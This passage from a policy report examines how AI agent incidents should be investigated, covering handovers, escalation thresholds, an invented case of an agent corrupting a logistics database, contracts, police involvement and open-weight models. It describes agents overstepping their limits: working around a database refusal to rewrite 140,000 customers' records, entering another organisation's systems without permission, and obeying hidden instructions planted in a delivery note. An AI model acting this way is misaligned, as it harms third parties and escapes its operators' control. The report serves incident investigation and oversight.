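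One objection is that every handover loses information. For example, the OpenAI leaders who responded to the July 4 compromise didn't know about the message board that other staff had recognised in June. If two teams at one company can fail to share a fact that important, three organisations could easily lose more.

Handovers can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose the harmed company rebuilds a server, destroying the only copy of a log. It may say nobody asked it to keep the log, while the preservation lead says the server was still part of containment.

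A few rules would reduce both problems. The coordinator stays from the first day to the final report. Each new leader starts before the previous one leaves, and the previous leader remains responsible until the new one signs for the evidence. Nobody deletes or rebuilds anything without telling the coordinator, except to stop harm in progress. A coordinator who knew about both the June alert and the July compromise might have connected them, but only if someone had reported the message board.

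The objection holds for small incidents, where handing over the investigation would cause more problems than a biased leader would. If an agent sends a supplier fifty duplicate orders, one company should run the whole investigation and share its logs with the other.

### When should an outsider take over?

Somebody has to decide quickly which incidents are serious, but Sidhu and colleagues found no industry-wide standard for doing this. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and tested them on ten incidents. They designed the criteria to decide when an incident needs international coordination, so it is an inference that the criteria can also be used to choose an investigator.

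Three kinds of incident take priority over most others: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. These count as serious even without confirmed harm, because waiting for confirmation may leave it too late to act. Under another criterion, investigators assess small incidents with the same root cause together, so they could catch a model that does slight damage to each of thirty companies.

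For ordinary damage, Gomez and colleagues prefer measurable thresholds like those in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms. The Act's thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000. California's threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, so a wide range of damage falls below it.

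The trigger should also be something people can observe on the first day. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois has adopted the same definition as California and New York, including the trigger that depends on deception. An investigation may be the only way to establish deception, so it makes little sense to require that finding before anyone reports.

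A workable rule, again an inference, would be to bring in an outside lead if an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission, or if the damage passed two of the financial-sector thresholds. The July attack would have met the first condition. A dispute between the companies shouldn't be enough by itself, because any company could then bring in the board by disagreeing.

### An invented case: the logistics database

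A retailer manages its deliveries with an agent built on a developer's model. The agent has a login to a logistics company's database. One Monday night, it finds some duplicate bookings and tries to correct them, but the database rejects the command. The agent tries a different command, which rewrites the delivery records of 140,000 customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the retailer. The database is unusable for 30 hours, and the logistics company loses $2 million.

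The logistics company blames the model for working around a refusal. The developer says the retailer's login should never have been able to change other customers' records. The case meets three of the financial-sector thresholds. The state laws would not require a report, because nobody has died and the loss is far below $1 billion.

| Step | Who decides under today's voluntary conditions | Who decides with a public board | Basis for the board's version |
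|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1: stop the damage | The logistics company blocks the login, and the retailer pauses the agent | The same | Ordinary incident response |
| Day 1: tell others | The logistics company tells the retailer, which decides whether to tell the developer | The law requires the logistics company and the retailer to send the board a short notice naming the developer | Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice first. Requiring it from both companies is an inference. |
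| Day 1: keep evidence | Each company, subject to any duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit | The law requires all three to keep everything, and the board appoints a coordinator | Transport-board rules. The coordinator is an inference. |
| Day 2: choose a leader | The logistics company hires a forensic firm through its lawyers | The board checks the thresholds and takes over | Gomez and colleagues supply the thresholds. This use of them is an inference. |
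| Weeks 1–6: find the cause | Each company investigates separately | The board sets the tests, and the developer's engineers run them under supervision | Ezell and colleagues propose on-site access for severe incidents |
| Weeks 7–10: settle disputes | The companies negotiate, or a court decides | The board decides, after all three comment on a draft | Annex 13's comment procedure |
| Week 12: publish | The companies decide whether to publish anything | The board publishes its report with any objections attached | Transport-board practice. The deadline is an inference. |

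**If cooperation is voluntary**, the logistics company knows only that the commands came from the retailer's login. It asks the retailer to keep its records. The retailer's cautious lawyers don't name the developer until day 40. The developer deletes transcripts after 30 days, so the record of the agent's reasoning is gone by then. The retailer still has a log of tool calls, which shows what the agent did but not why.

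The forensic firm concludes that the login was too broad. This is true, and it also suits the developer, which says its model works properly when accounts are suitably limited. Nobody outside the developer can test that claim. The companies settle in the fifth month and agree to keep the terms confidential. The logistics company restricts the login, but the developer changes nothing, and thousands of other customers keep using the model.

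The public never hears about it. Fortune (2026) similarly argued that if the developers had kept quiet about the summer's real incidents, no independent institution would have discovered what happened or required them to disclose it. A victim can go public, as Hugging Face did, but the logistics company is reluctant to reveal its weak login.

If the retailer had named the developer on the first day, and the developer had invited METR in, the three companies might have found the cause as reliably as a board would, and perhaps sooner. But both decisions would have been voluntary, and both companies had something to lose.

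**With a public board**, the transcripts survive. The coordinator also asks for the developer's change log, which Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for every model version. The log shows an update three days before the damage. The board can now test the two possible causes, the update and the login, together.

The developer's engineers restore the agent to the moment after the database rejected its first command. They use a copy of the database, so the tests can't harm anyone. They run the old and updated models 100 times each with the broad login, then 100 times each with a login limited to the retailer's own records. The invented results show how many runs damaged other customers' records.

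| Model | Limited login | Broad login |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| After the update | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

With the broad login, the update raised the rate by 55 percentage points, plus or minus about 10, so chance can't explain the increase. Each company was right about the other's mistake, because a limited login would have prevented all the damage and reversing the update would have prevented about eleven-twelfths of it.

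The transcripts show that in about 60 of the limited-login runs, the updated model still tried to change other customers' records, and only the database stopped it. This is the most important finding for everyone else, because any other company that has given an agent too broad a login is at risk. The board warns these companies in week four, before finishing the report, and the developer withdraws the update.

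The board's version has drawbacks. The developer's engineers spend weeks on the tests, and the logistics company's security failure becomes public. A board with few investigators might also have to pass over a $2 million case, or appoint a nonprofit or forensic firm to run it. Appointing an outside investigator might work well, because the board would choose the investigator and could still compel the evidence.

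### Settling the facts and publishing them

The companies will dispute different kinds of question, and each needs a different method. Investigators can match logs to settle whether a command arrived at 02:14, and use reruns to settle whether the update made the agent more reckless. Who should have prevented the damage depends on contracts and the law, so the board should leave that question to a court.

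Some facts will stay uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues mention that an incident report could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The board could similarly mark each cause as established, probable or unresolved, and add what evidence would settle it. If a company still disagrees with a finding, the report should include its objection beside that finding.

The published report should include the timeline, the causes, the test results and a list of missing evidence. It should leave out customers' addresses, working attack methods and anything from training that the findings don't depend on. The logistics company's experts could read the full version in confidence. If the board later finds a mistake, it should publish a dated correction. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends the July corrections, arguing that changing the claims silently would have been the failure.

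### What contracts could add without a board

Contracts could fix many of the problems with a voluntary investigation. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store full logs for a default period and keep them longer when an investigation needs them. They also recommend longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases, and a secure way for investigators to use the model after a severe incident. They don't draft contract clauses, so turning these recommendations into contract terms is this report's inference.

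The developer's contract with the retailer could require both companies to stop deleting records within an hour of hearing about damage and to identify each other to the victim within a day. If the developer didn't store transcripts, the retailer would have to. If the damage exceeded an agreed level, both would have to accept an outside investigator and let that person rerun the exact model version. Neither could use confidentiality to withhold facts about what the agent did to the victim's systems.

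The victim hasn't signed this contract, but the logistics company has some leverage because it decides who can connect to its database. It could refuse any agent whose operator and developer haven't promised to cooperate with it directly. That requirement would have saved the transcripts in this case.

The clause wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face, whose intruders connected without permission. A developer could make the same promise publicly to anyone its agents harm, but a victim might find that hard to enforce. Bloch advises boards of directors to check that they have rehearsed their response to an autonomous AI attack. Companies that share a clause could rehearse together, which would show whether the contact details work before anyone needs them.

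### When the police are also investigating

If the transcripts show that the agent had read a delivery note with hidden instructions to rewrite the records, somebody may have attacked the logistics company on purpose. The police should then lead the search for that person, while the board continues to investigate why the model followed the instructions.

The two inquiries can run at the same time. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But a faulty model needs to be repaired whether or not prosecutors find anyone to charge.

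Interviews are harder to share than logs because an engineer who might face charges will say less to everyone. The board and the police should agree on the first day who interviews whom, and should tell each witness whether the police can get the interview record. The police could ask the board to withhold the hidden instructions for a fixed time, but not the warning to other companies. These arrangements are inferences too.

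### When the companies are in different countries

Suppose the logistics company is Dutch and the developer American. If the two countries followed Annex 13's rule on leadership, the Netherlands would lead the investigation, but the transcripts and weights would be in the United States. A Dutch investigator would need an American agency to collect them, and the United States has no board that could do this.

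The EU offers a partial way around this. If the developer sells the model in Europe, the AI Office can itself demand documents and access, though its job is to enforce the AI Act, not to determine what happened to one database. Arnold and Llerena note that the act also lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, which would help American investigators learn from a European case. But the Dutch need evidence from the US, where some state laws restrict what states can share from companies' assessments of their internal models.

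An agreement between the two governments could allow one joint set of tests at the developer's offices, with investigators from both countries present. Otherwise the Dutch would have to rely on American conclusions that they couldn't check.

### When no developer is in control

The retailer could instead have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It would then hold the transcripts, and the original developer might not know that the retailer existed. The board would treat the retailer as the main source of evidence and the developer as a witness about training.

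With an open-weight model, investigators could download the weights and run their tests without asking the developer. Other researchers could repeat the tests, which they can't do with OpenAI's research model. But weights are only part of white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an investigator may have a model's weights but not its training data. A US board, for example, couldn't easily compel a developer in China to hand over training records.

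The retailer may also have modified the model. Investigators would need the exact version the retailer used, and they could compare it with the original to see whether the change caused the behaviour. If the retailer had deleted that version, fingerprinting methods might show which model a surviving copy came from, but not what the deleted version would have done.

If nobody knows who ran the agent, the harmed company and the police have to lead, starting with the cloud provider or network the agent used. Even if they find the operator, nobody can recall a model thousands of people have downloaded. The board would then help most by publishing a warning to other companies, as soon as the tests support it, about what the model does and which permissions to remove.
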